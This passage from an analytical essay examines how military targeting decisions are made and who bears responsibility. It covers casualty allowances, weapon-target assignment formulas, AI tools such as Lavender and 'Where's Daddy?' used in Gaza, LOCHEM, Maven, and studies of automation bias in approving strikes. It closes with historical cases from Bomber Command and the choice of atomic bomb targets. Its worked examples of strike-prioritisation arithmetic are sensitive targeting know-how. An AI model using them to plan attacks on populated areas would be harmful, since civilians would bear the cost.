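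Official texts describe the first use. In French doctrine from the armed forces' joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014), the estimate helps a decision-maker weigh the risk against the expected military advantage. Under the American instruction of 2009, the commander considers whether the harm would be excessive and whether the decision must go higher. But the instruction's explanation of the casualty estimate repeats only the second question, which a commander can answer by looking up the cutoff. Gersten's "There's 4. I'm in" also sounds much more like a permission than a trigger.

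The Israeli order of 7 October let officers risk up to 20 lives but did not require them to, so it could have worked as a limit or as a blanket permission. Abraham's sources said that in practice the allowance covered all suspected junior militants, whatever their rank, age or importance, and that nobody weighed the individual case. The military's stated rules require a separate assessment for each strike. The best evidence would be how often officers refused strikes expected to kill fewer than 20 bystanders. If they almost never did, the allowance worked as a blanket permission, despite the rules.

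### Can one number fit a whole class of strikes?

Proportionality is the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An allowance limits the harm but doesn't account for the advantage expected from a particular strike.

Suppose an army considers bombing the homes of 100 junior fighters and expects each strike to kill ten neighbours and relatives. An officer who studied every case might find that 20 of the men were building rockets and that killing the other 80 would achieve too little to justify the bystanders' deaths. That officer would approve 20 strikes, which would kill about 200 bystanders. An officer who only checked that ten deaths was below a limit of 20 per strike would approve all 100 strikes, which would kill about 1,000 bystanders, including about 800 in strikes the first officer had judged excessive.

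A defender of the number could reply that officers often can't tell which 20 men build rockets. In that case all 100 look alike, and judging them as a class is the best anyone can do. This is a fair point, but an officer who considers that each man has only a one in five chance of being a rocket builder may still decide that a strike on him isn't worth ten lives, and then none of the strikes should go ahead.

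Consistency is a better argument for a numerical cutoff, because without one a family's survival may depend on which officer is on duty. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that a cutoff forces commanders to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. Chris Woods, who then headed a group that monitors civilian harm, said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians. David Deptula, a retired general, objected that a cutoff of zero goes well beyond what the law requires and gives groups like the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

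A limit on bystander deaths restrains officers only if it is lower than the number they would accept without it. An officer who would have accepted 12 deaths cannot do so under a limit of five, but could take a limit of 20 as a sign that 12 is normal. A low limit should be most useful when officers are angry. Five senior Israeli officers used the same slang phrase, meaning to attack an enemy without restraint, to describe the mood after the Hamas attack. But their leaders set the limit about seven hours after the attack began, when the leaders were probably no calmer than the officers.

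### The person who sets the number

Raising an allowance from five bystander deaths to 20 matters to people in buildings where the estimate is between six and 20, because bombing those buildings used to require permission from higher up. It makes no difference where the estimate was already five or less. The higher allowance may explain why one family died when a similar family survived an earlier war, but why the army bombed their building and not one across the street depends on who was on the target list.

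Leaders have a lot of control over the limit on bystander deaths. The order of 7 October took effect at once, and another order four weeks later halved the limit for many strikes. Leaders don't know who the victims will be, but they can multiply the limit by the number of strikes they expect and see how many deaths they are prepared to accept. By setting it, they also influence how much the officers below them know. Israeli officers could sometimes trace the phones of a building's residents, which might take more than an hour. An officer with a rough estimate of four bystander deaths has a strong reason to trace the phones if the limit is zero, and very little reason if it is 20.

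Whether the number shows disregard for bystanders' lives depends on how a leader chose it. A leader who considers what killing a junior fighter is worth and checks whether the estimates are reliable has taken the bystanders seriously, even if the number is too high. It is much harder to say that of a leader who picks a number because a lower one would slow the bombing.

The high command clearly had the authority to decide which rank could approve which strikes. It is less clear that anyone can decide in advance that 20 bystander deaths are acceptable for a whole class of targets. If an officer approves a strike expected to kill 18 bystanders only because 18 is less than 20, then only the person who set the limit judged whether those lives were worth risking, and that person may have done so before anyone had chosen the building.

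## What do ranking and scheduling decide?

A casualty allowance determines which strikes may go ahead. If an army has permission for more strikes than it has the aircraft, bombs or time to carry out, planners must choose among them. They rank the targets, match a weapon to each and draw up a schedule. In the invented example above, this step cut the number of people from 2,500 to 250, the same proportion as the analysts cut.

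Officers ranked targets by hand long before they had AI. According to an American definition from the 1990s, reproduced in AIAI's *Joint Integrated Prioritized Target List*, the priorities were based on the component commands' recommendations and the joint commander's objectives, and in many cases the list simply combined the components' own lists.

### The weapon-target assignment problem

The standard mathematical model of this task is the weapon-target assignment problem. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes it for air defence, where the targets are incoming missiles, drones and aircraft. The same arithmetic also works when the targets are a list of buildings.

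Each target has a value, V, and each weapon has some probability of destroying it. A target's chance of surviving, S, is the chance that every weapon sent against it fails. If a weapon works 80 percent of the time, S is 0.2 with one weapon and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with two. The best plan is the one that minimises

V₁S₁ + V₂S₂ + … + VₙSₙ

while using each weapon once. The sum is the value the army can expect to leave standing. The formula takes the values as given, so somebody must already have decided that, say, a command post is worth twice as much as a truck park.

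Suppose an army has two of these weapons and three targets. Target A has a value of 10, and a strike on it would kill six civilians on average. B has a value of 8, with one expected civilian death, and C has a value of 5, with none. The standard formula ignores civilian deaths, so we add a penalty for each one. We also assume the civilians die whether or not the weapon destroys its target.

| Targets struck | Value left standing | Expected civilian deaths | Total with no penalty | Total with a penalty of 1 per death |
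|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8.6 | 7 | **8.6** | 15.6 |
| A and C | 11.0 | 6 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| B and C | 12.6 | 1 | 12.6 | **13.6** |

The best plan is to strike A and B when there is no penalty, and B and C when the penalty is 1. Sending both weapons to the same target is not best at either setting. The best plan changes at the penalty that makes A and C equally good targets. A strike on A removes 8 points of value on average and incurs the penalty six times, while a strike on C removes 4 points and incurs no penalty, so the two are equal when the penalty is (8 − 4) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

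The penalty led the army to strike C instead of A, though whoever set it may never have heard of either. This saved about six civilians near A and exposed the people at C to attack.

A small difference of opinion can change which target is struck. A commander who thinks destroying A is worth 16 civilian lives has a penalty of 10 ÷ 16, or 0.63, and strikes A. One who thinks it is worth 14 has a penalty of 0.71 and strikes C instead. They disagree only because weapons are scarce, and both would accept six deaths to destroy A if it were the only target.

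A casualty allowance determines which strikes are permitted but, unlike a penalty, doesn't affect their order. Under an allowance of 20 with no penalty, all three strikes are permitted, and A and B come first. Whether a permitted strike would kill one bystander or 19 makes no difference to its place in the order.

Other inputs can also reverse the result. With the penalty at 1, A displaces C again if an analyst values A at 13 instead of 10, or if staff expect a strike on A to kill three civilians instead of six.

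The goal is also a choice. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) includes a model that maximises the chance of hitting every target. Suppose there are three weapons, A is worth 30 and the calculation leaves out civilian deaths. The standard formula assigns two weapons to A, one to B and none to C. The other model assigns one to each, because all three can be hit only if each gets a weapon.

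A person can easily check the nine ways of assigning two weapons to three targets. With 200 weapons and 200 targets, the number of possible plans has 461 digits. Pytlak and colleagues write that solving a problem of that size in its original form takes at least several tens of minutes, but that newer methods can handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets. A planner reading the result can judge whether a particular bomb suits a particular building, but will find it much harder to see which other building would have got the bomb if somebody had chosen a slightly different penalty.

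None of this requires machine learning. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out that militaries have used rule-based planning tools for decades. As long as people supply the values and the penalty, their judgment helps explain who died, which is what Davidovic asks for. Human judgment would explain less if an AI agent supplied them instead.

### Fire Factory, LOCHEM and Maven

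Israel's Fire Factory does this kind of planning. According to a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023), it takes targets the military has already approved, calculates the munitions needed, ranks thousands of targets, assigns them to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule. An Israeli official said that people vet and approve the individual targets and the raid plans. Supporters of such software told Bloomberg it could reduce casualties. The worked case shows that it could, but only if expected civilian deaths affect the ranking. It is not publicly known whether they do in Fire Factory. The report appeared three months before the Gaza war, so it can't show how planners used the software there.

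Israel used a newer system, LOCHEM, against Iran in 2026. Colonel Rotem Beshi, who commands the military data unit that runs it, told The Jerusalem Post that LOCHEM handled all the planning for the attacks. The unit's tools "helped decide priorities" and helped plan whole waves of strikes. They could also influence an aircraft's route so that it concentrated on some targets more than others. Asked for examples of how the system had affected the priority of some 4,800 Iranian targets, Beshi spoke only in general terms. Priorities correspond to the values in the formula, so if software helped set them, people had less influence over the plan than the worked case assumes, though how much less depends on what "helped" means.

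Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying The Economist, reports that Israeli officers came to the joint preparations before the war with a list of thousands of Iranian targets, each already matched with suitable munitions. The list included the homes of Iranian leaders.

Commanders can also use Maven to rank targets by strategic importance, according to Klare, and it can suggest munitions and the unit best placed to strike. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks aircraft or other "assets" for a strike, and public demonstrations in which the user compares these assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. The same screen can show where civilians are, but it isn't clear whether their presence affects the ranking.

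How the jets are ranked could matter even when nobody doubts the target. Suppose one jet is five minutes away with a 2,000-pound bomb and another is 15 minutes away with a 250-pound bomb. Saving ten minutes may matter a lot if the target is a missile launcher about to move. But if it is an apartment, putting the faster jet first could kill the neighbours for very little gain.

In Gaza, the choice of bomb reportedly determined which suspected junior militants the army attacked. Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior suspects marked by Lavender, to save more expensive weapons. One explained that killing a man in a high-rise without destroying the whole building required a precise "floor bomb", which the army did not want to use on a junior suspect. If he lived in a building of a few floors, officers could bomb all of it. Two men with the same score, and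 their neighbours, could therefore live or die depending on the height of their buildings.

CNN reported a US estimate that about 45 percent of the Israeli air force's munitions in Gaza were unguided. The Israeli military told CNN that it was devoting "vast resources" to minimising harm to civilians.

### "Where's Daddy?" and the hour of the strike

A schedule also affects who else is in the building. Missiles hit the school in Minab on a Saturday morning, during lessons. The school would almost certainly have been empty at three in the morning.

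Abraham's sources said the army used several programs to track suspects in Gaza, including one called "Where's Daddy?". Officers entered the names of people they wanted to attack. The software followed thousands of them at once and sent an alert when one came home, and an officer then marked the house for bombing. One source described entering hundreds of names and then waiting "to see who you can kill". Israeli intelligence veterans confirmed in separate interviews, published by the London Review of Books, that the system alerts the air force when targets enter their family homes. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it more cautiously, as a tool that "purports to determine" when a target is in a particular place.

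The strikes usually came at night, when the whole family was home. Abraham's sources said the army preferred to strike homes because they were easier to find than a man on the move. Surveillance systems could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house. Whoever made a man's arrival at home the trigger for a strike almost certainly realised that his children would often be there, even without wanting them to die.

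Abraham's sources agreed with the Israeli military that Hamas used civilian sites, but said the army routinely bombed suspects in homes where there was no military activity. According to UN figures Abraham cites, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war belonged to 1,340 families. This fits the sources' account of bombed homes, but it doesn't show how many of those strikes followed an alert from the software.

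The worked case can help explain why an army might not wait until fewer civilians are nearby. Suppose target A, a man worth 8 points, is at home with six relatives at night and works near one civilian by day. With a penalty of 1 point for each civilian, a night strike is worth 8 − 6 = 2 points and a day strike is worth 8 − 1 = 7. Waiting is better if the army has more than a 2 in 7 chance, about 29 percent, of finding him the next day. With no penalty, both strikes are worth 8 points, so any risk of losing him is a reason to bomb the house now.

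The casualty allowance also affected how many strikes were possible. B., the senior officer who described Lavender's threshold, said the limit fell from 15 civilians to five for a time, which made attacks very difficult because "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". The home trigger thus led to many more strikes when the limit was high. Under a limit of five, officers would have had to find many suspects elsewhere or leave them alone.

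Alerts can also go out of date. If a man goes home at nine and leaves at midnight, a bomb that falls at five in the morning kills only his family. One of Abraham's sources, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), recalled many attacks on houses where the target "wasn't even home". Nobody had selected the people who died in these attacks, and a check just before the strike might have saved them.

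### Does a low rank only delay a strike?

A planner might object that ranking doesn't decide who dies, because the commander has already approved every target on the list and a low rank only delays the strike.

Sometimes this is true. A truce in Gaza ended on 1 December 2023, and Israel's air force hit more than 3,500 sites over roughly the next two weeks, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). For targets already on the list in November, the truce may have meant only a week's delay. But even a short delay can change which bystanders die, because some families flee in the meantime and others take in relatives.

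The objection fails if the war stops before the army reaches the end of the list. In late March 2026, President Trump said the United States had "another 3,554" targets left in Iran (Firstpost, 2026). On 7 April the two sides agreed to a ceasefire (Associated Press, *The Latest*, 2026). In May, Trump estimated that US forces had hit roughly 70 percent of their targets and could finish the rest in two more weeks, but he called the remaining strikes "final touches" (Air Force Times, 2026).

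If the 13,000 targets struck by 6 April were 70 percent of the list, the full list had about 18,600 targets and some 5,600 were left. At the campaign's average of 342 strikes a day, those would have taken another 16 days, which roughly fits Trump's two weeks. Real campaigns don't follow a list so neatly, but if US forces had worked strictly down this one, they would have hit target 12,900 on the last day and spared target 13,100. The confrontation continued after April, so US forces may have hit some of the remaining targets since.

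An army can run short of bombs before it has attacked everyone on its list. One of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly because the army wanted to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other sources said it went on longer. If the first account is right, many men on the list survived because planners had put others first while bombs were plentiful.

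New targets can also keep pushing old ones down the list. Trump said there was "practically nothing left" to hit in Iran when US forces had struck about 6,000 targets. Three weeks later, Defense One (2026) reported, the number had passed 12,000. If an army strikes 300 targets a day and analysts add 300 higher-priority ones each day, the army never reaches the target at the bottom.

Planners can often foresee this. They may not know when a ceasefire will begin, but they know roughly how many bombs they have. If they have enough for 13,000 strikes and a list of 18,600 targets, they know they won't strike thousands of the lowest-ranked targets, at least until more bombs arrive.

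## Does the person who approves a strike still decide?

A schedule of strikes is only a proposal until an authorized officer approves it. Both militaries point to that approval when critics ask who is in charge. Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions also covered "what not to shoot, and when to shoot", according to The Washington Post. The IDF responded to the reports about Lavender by saying that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of targets, according to The Conversation. The IDF's rules also require an officer to review every recommendation before a commander decides on the strike.

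These statements are about who has the final say, and they would be true whether an officer studied each file for an hour or approved one every second. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

To decide on a strike rather than just sign for it, an officer needs time to consider the case and some information that does not come from whoever recommended the target. The officer also needs an alternative to approving, and must be free to choose it without a superior reversing or punishing that choice. A record of past refusals is probably the best evidence outsiders could get that these conditions hold, although an officer can have the power to refuse and never need it.

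### Twenty seconds

One of Abraham's sources reported spending about 20 seconds on each target Lavender had marked, mostly to make sure the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told Middle East Eye that having a person review every AI-generated target in Gaza was "not feasible at all".

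Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. They cite the Post's investigation, but its sources said vetting could take as little as three minutes, which is longer than 20 seconds but still short. The two figures may also describe different steps, since checking a name is less work than vetting a whole target.

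The Israeli military could probably settle this question. Filler points out in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that AI systems can keep detailed records of what information people considered and which options they rejected. If Israel's systems log when an officer opens and approves a file, the military already has the review times.

How much time an officer needs depends on the task. Twenty seconds is enough to read a one-line warning, but not to compare two satellite images. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes an imaginary officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a recommended strike and a legal adviser who has 30. The recommendation draws on sixteen hours of work by a partner's intelligence staff, whom the officer has never met. Ninety seconds might be enough if that work is good, but the officer has no obvious way to check.

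### Checking with the same information

A second check helps most when the second person doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose analysts miss 10 percent of the false targets that reach them, and the approving officer misses 20 percent. If the officer uses separate sources, only 2 percent of false targets get past both. If the officer reads only the analysts' summary, and it contains no sign of the mistake, 10 percent get through, the same as if there were no officer. That seems to have happened in Minab, where everyone relied on the same record.

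People are also bad at noticing what a file leaves out. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) applies the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people build the best story they can from the information in front of them and treat missing information as if it did not exist. The software shows its list of targets on the screen, but evidence that a man on the list is a baker takes effort to find, and perhaps nobody has looked for it.

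A commander may understand a recommendation and still not see why it is good, so more information doesn't always solve the problem. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson describes a 2016 match in which a program playing the board game Go made a move that expert commentators thought was a mistake but that helped it win. A commander who gets advice like that must either trust the machine or refuse the advice and perhaps lose a large advantage. Simpson is writing about whole plans, such as where to send forces. The problem is smaller when the question is whether a man is a fighter, because the commander can at least ask to see the evidence.

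### Do people follow the machine?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on this question. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

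| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants it could be wrong. They still rated its intelligence highly, and those in the online experiment thought it was better at the task than they were.

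But the participants had almost nothing else to go on. On average, they rated their confidence in their first answers at about 55 out of 100, and nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right in earlier rounds. It may be sensible for someone with a vague memory to defer to a confident partner. Those who changed their minds had been less sure initially, and people were less willing to switch if they had first seen civilians. The researchers did not mean the task to resemble real targeting, but it is good evidence of how much a plausible adviser influences someone who can't check the advice, such as an officer with little information about a target.

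Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape, with seven or ten seconds for each. An AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random. People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The researchers estimated that when the advice came from an AI, people with the least background in AI would switch 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. People seem to trust AI more once they know a little about it, and to be more careful once they know a lot. Switching was not necessarily a mistake, though, since some of the advice was correct.

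Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the plane to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the comparison group did so in 9 percent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, about 8 percent of cadets and 18 percent of the comparison group followed it. Both groups made the opposite mistake far more often, rejecting correct advice in about 45 percent of trials.

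The cadets may not have been more sceptical of AI in particular. They changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for a machine, and nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, which is a sensible way to treat advice. But they were cadets rather than commanders, and identifying a plane is much simpler than approving a strike.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, is the closest match to the real task. The researchers rebuilt a military targeting system, tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, and found that they were averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, gives what appears to be a co-author's account of the same work. Participants were more willing to approve a strike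 when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. More detailed information closed the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

This seriously challenges the common assumption that officers defer to machines. Still, it compares trust in software with trust in human analysts, and an officer can trust both too much. If officers hypothetically approved 90 percent of the analysts' targets and 80 percent of the software's, they would be averse to the algorithm but still approve most of its targets. Closing the gap is only an improvement if the recommendations are good. A reader's summary posted under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) adds that participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, an effect that can't be attributed to the software.

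Officers' own accounts of their trust in AI are weaker evidence. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about trusting AI in strategic decisions rather than in particular strikes. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, nobody advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, but many of Holbrook's participants might not have mentioned it either.

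Both kinds of mistake have killed people in military operations. Horowitz and Kahn recount that two accidents involving Patriot missile crews killed three people in 2003, partly because the system misidentified aircraft and the crews were used to relying on its automated settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

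None of these experiments tested pressure from a superior to produce more targets quickly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that if standing procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the resulting overreliance comes from a decision higher up, not from the operator's bias. Abraham's sources described something very similar when they said they were in effect asked to treat Lavender's output as an order. So the Israeli experiment and the accounts of 20-second checks can both be right, because an officer who would question the software if left alone may stop when told to trust it.

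### Who makes time scarce?

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two ways a person can run out of time. Sometimes the situation imposes the deadline. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, so a leader who receives a warning has to respond within that time. In Gaza, they argue, the military created the shortage of time.

They argue that software produces targets faster than people can review them, so the reviewers become the bottleneck. Commanders could let the files pile up, but they want strikes, so they press reviewers to keep up with the software. One of +972's sources compared the work to a factory and said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Under that pressure, reviewers rely on quick, intuitive judgment, which makes them more likely to accept whatever is on the screen.

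The evidence for this comes from a small number of unnamed sources, and the IDF disputes their picture of how its officers work. The distinction is also not always clear, because some targets in a conventional war, such as rocket launchers, soon move. One way to tell the two kinds of scarcity apart is to ask what would happen if approval took an extra hour. If the target would escape, the deadline is at least partly real. If the unit would only strike 90 buildings that day instead of 100, someone in the chain of command created the deadline and could relax it.

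Faster software could give people more time to check targets. If it cuts the work of preparing a file from a day to an hour, an army that keeps the number of targets the same can spend the rest of the day checking. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that this would work for nuclear warnings, because checking the software's answer could use up all the minutes it saved. A target list for a city has no such time limit, so the saved time is lost mainly when commanders spend it on more targets.

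Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that an operator who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a target is a civilian. Refusing has a 70 percent chance of sparing a real fighter, who may later kill someone, and the officer's name is on the refusal. Approving has a 30 percent chance of killing a civilian, whom the army may never identify. An officer worried about promotion will approve, even if they privately think the risk is too high.

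### Alternatives to yes

On paper, a commander can always refuse a strike, but an AI system may already have filtered out some of the best alternatives. War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommended it. When the options have been filtered, the commander doesn't know there were others. Trusting the software less would not help much, because the commander would still see the same short list.

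*Don't blame me*, a study by Faas and colleagues, shows how an AI that narrows a person's options can affect how responsible that person feels. In the study, 274 people watched over a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times, with seven seconds to respond each time. The AI left them six, four, two or one action to choose from. People left with one action rated themselves less responsible for a crash than the others did, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

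This result could mislead a designer. A screen that offers "strike now" and "strike tonight" may give an officer a strong feeling of having chosen, though neither option leaves the man alive. The researchers warn against such pseudo-choices. Their participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Refusing a strike, by contrast, usually does keep someone alive, at least for a while. People with only one action available also made better decisions, because the AI in the experiment always left the correct action open, which no targeting system is guaranteed to do.

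A commander should have more choices than approving or rejecting a strike. Under the procedure Ekelhof describes, the commander can suspend a target until the intelligence improves, and could presumably ask for a smaller bomb or a different hour. The commander can also leave a lawful target alone, so finding that a strike is lawful doesn't settle whether to carry it out. Shereshevsky points out that the law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require them, and that armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't attack everything.

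### Counting refusals

Gersten's recollection that General Austin agreed "100 times out of 100" is about the closest public evidence of how often approvers refuse strikes. Neither Israel nor the United States is known to have published a refusal rate for Gaza or Iran.

A run of approvals can be evidence that an officer isn't reading the files properly, but only if the error rate is known. Suppose 10 percent of files are wrong and an officer who reads them properly catches half the errors. That officer should refuse about one file in 20, so the chance of approving 100 in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. An officer who does so is almost certainly not reading properly. If only 1 file in 1,000 is wrong, an officer who reads properly would usually approve 100 in a row.

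A commander may also refuse few targets only because staff have stopped sending the files they expect the commander to refuse. The number of refusals can also be misleadingly high if analysts pad the list with weak targets because they expect the commander to cut some.

An army could test whether officers check the files they approve by adding a few deliberately false ones to the queue and removing them before any strike, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons. If officers approved a bakery labelled as a command post, even though the file included a photograph of the bakery, that would be better evidence of how carefully they review targets than any average review time.

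### The case for the final approval

Unlike people at earlier steps, the commander who approves a strike can refuse it over any kind of mistake. An analyst can correct an identification, and a weaponeer can choose a smaller bomb, but the commander can refuse because the target is wrong, the bomb is too big, the neighbours are at home or the strike isn't worth it. The commander may also be the only person who sees all those facts together. The crew can still call off an attack, but it usually has less information and is under orders to carry it out.

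Approval also turns a target file from a suggestion that nobody may act on into orders for crews, and makes the strike the army's own act. Filler compares the commander to a ship's captain, who answers for a collision even after sleeping through it. In Filler's view, a commander who follows an algorithm without questioning it gives up a judgment that was the commander's to make, like one who orders artillery fire on an unverified report.

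This argument is convincing about who should decide but less so about who did, because a captain can be responsible for a collision without having steered the ship. Whether the approval reduces the blame on the people who prepared the file is a separate question.

The best defence of quick approvals is that commanders have always depended on staff. A general who repeated every analyst's work would approve very few strikes and probably make more mistakes than the analysts. A commander with four hours for 100 files could give each one 2.4 minutes. If the staff mark ten as doubtful, the commander can instead spend 15 minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the rest, and the one-minute approvals may then be sound.

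Fully checking only the ten doubtful files out of 100 is sound only if the staff picked the right ten. The commander can set the criteria for doubt, such as a building record more than two years old, and pull a few of the other 90 files at random for a full check. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly had a warning of this kind and skipped the extra check.

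## How was the responsibility of distant planners judged in earlier wars?

Long before AI, people in offices chose targets for others to bomb. Many of their papers are now public and show fairly well who chose the victims in British and American bombing and in plans for nuclear war, but the blame often fell on someone else or on nobody. The best-known ruling on a man who killed from a desk comes from a different kind of case, the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps.

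### Bomber Command in 1942

On 14 February 1942, Britain's Air Ministry told Bomber Command to focus on "the morale of the enemy civil population and in particular the industrial workers". The directive, quoted in World War Two Daily's *Saturday 14 February 1942* (2019), authorised the force to attack "without restriction". The next day Charles Portal, the head of the air force, wanted it made clear that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories.

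Bomber Command attacked cities partly because they were the only targets average crews could reliably find night after night, according to a speaker in the documentary *Area bombing*. Britain also had few other ways of striking Germany. Norman Bottomley's directive to Bomber Command of 14 February 1942 urged the force to make full use of new equipment for finding targets, because the Germans might take six months to work out what it was. The directive also gave a reason for attacking cities. According to *Area bombing*, the British government would have considered such an order illegal before the war.

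Six weeks later Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, estimated what the policy might achieve. His paper, reproduced in Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum*, used data from German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other places. On average, a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area had destroyed 20 to 40 homes and made 100 to 200 people homeless. A new bomber would fly about 14 missions with three tons each time, so it would drop about 40 tons in its lifetime and make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.

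Lindemann expected Britain to have 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Half of their total load would be 200,000 tons. Dropped on the 58 German towns with more than 100,000 people, that would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless, though only 22 million lived there. He counted homes, not deaths, although destroying homes at night would also kill some of the people asleep in them.

Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, wrote to Churchill on 6 April 1942 that he found the calculations "simple, clear and convincing", provided that Britain could build enough bombers. Henry Tizard, another scientific adviser, wrote to Cherwell on 20 April that he doubted the policy could be decisive before mid-1943. They seem to have disagreed about whether the bombing would work in time, rather than about whether to bomb people's homes.

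The crews knew they were bombing a city, but they had little influence over who died there. A crew that turned back might save the people under its own bombs, but hundreds of other aircraft would still bomb the city. The crews also took most of the risk. More than 55,000 of the roughly 125,000 men who flew with Bomber Command had died by the end of the war.

The area bombing directive was issued before Arthur Harris took over Bomber Command later that February, though many people still think of the policy as his work. He pursued it with conviction. Churchill had supported the bombing but later tried to distance himself from it. In March 1945, after seeing accounts of the bombing of Dresden, he reopened the question of bombing policy in a minute that the International Churchill Society (2015) discusses. No court tried any of these men for the bombing.

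### Choosing cities for the atomic bomb

In May 1945, American officers and scientists met in Robert Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos to discuss where to drop the first atomic bombs. The minutes of this Target Committee (1945) list everyone present and the reasons for each choice. One member, Joyce Stearns, brought a list of five possible targets. He had looked for important targets in urban areas more than three miles across that a blast could damage effectively and that were unlikely to be attacked before August.

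| Target | Reasons in the minutes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | A million people, industries moving in from bombed cities, an intellectual centre | AA |
| Hiroshima | Army depot and port; nearby hills might focus the blast | AA |
| Yokohama | Untouched industry, but heavy anti-aircraft defences | A |
| Kokura Arsenal | One of Japan's largest arsenals, with urban buildings around it | A |
| Niigata | Port with machine-tool works and oil refineries | B |

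The committee wanted the bomb to have a great psychological effect on Japan and to impress the rest of the world. It saw an advantage in Kyoto because the people there were "more highly intelligent" and would better appreciate the weapon's significance. The members also agreed that any small military target should lie within a much larger area that the blast could damage, in case the crew placed the bomb badly, which made the homes around the target a margin for error.

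Stearns's third condition gave the five targets some protection from ordinary raids, because the air force agreed to reserve them so that they would be intact for the atomic bomb. Otherwise they might not have lasted long. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that American bombers planned to eliminate all of Japan's major cities by the beginning of 1946.

By late May the target list was Kokura, Hiroshima, Niigata and Kyoto. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, vetoed Kyoto because of its cultural importance, and Nagasaki took its place. His veto saved a city of a million people, but it exposed the people of Nagasaki instead and did not reduce the number of bombs. Similarly, an officer who strikes ten names off a list may only move the next ten up.

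The final choice between two cities then depended on the crew and the weather. On 9 August the crew of the second bomber set out for Kokura, found the arsenal hidden by cloud or smoke, and flew on to Nagasaki. The committee wanted crews to see the target before they dropped the bomb, so in May it had recommended sending weather aircraft to three alternative targets to let a crew switch in the last hour of the flight.

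President Truman had less influence on the choice of city than Stearns, Stimson or the clouds over Kokura. But he had the authority to decide whether to use the bomb at all, so he could have stopped both attacks. A separate group, the Interim Committee, had recommended using it without warning on a war plant surrounded by other buildings, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

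### "His is the signature"

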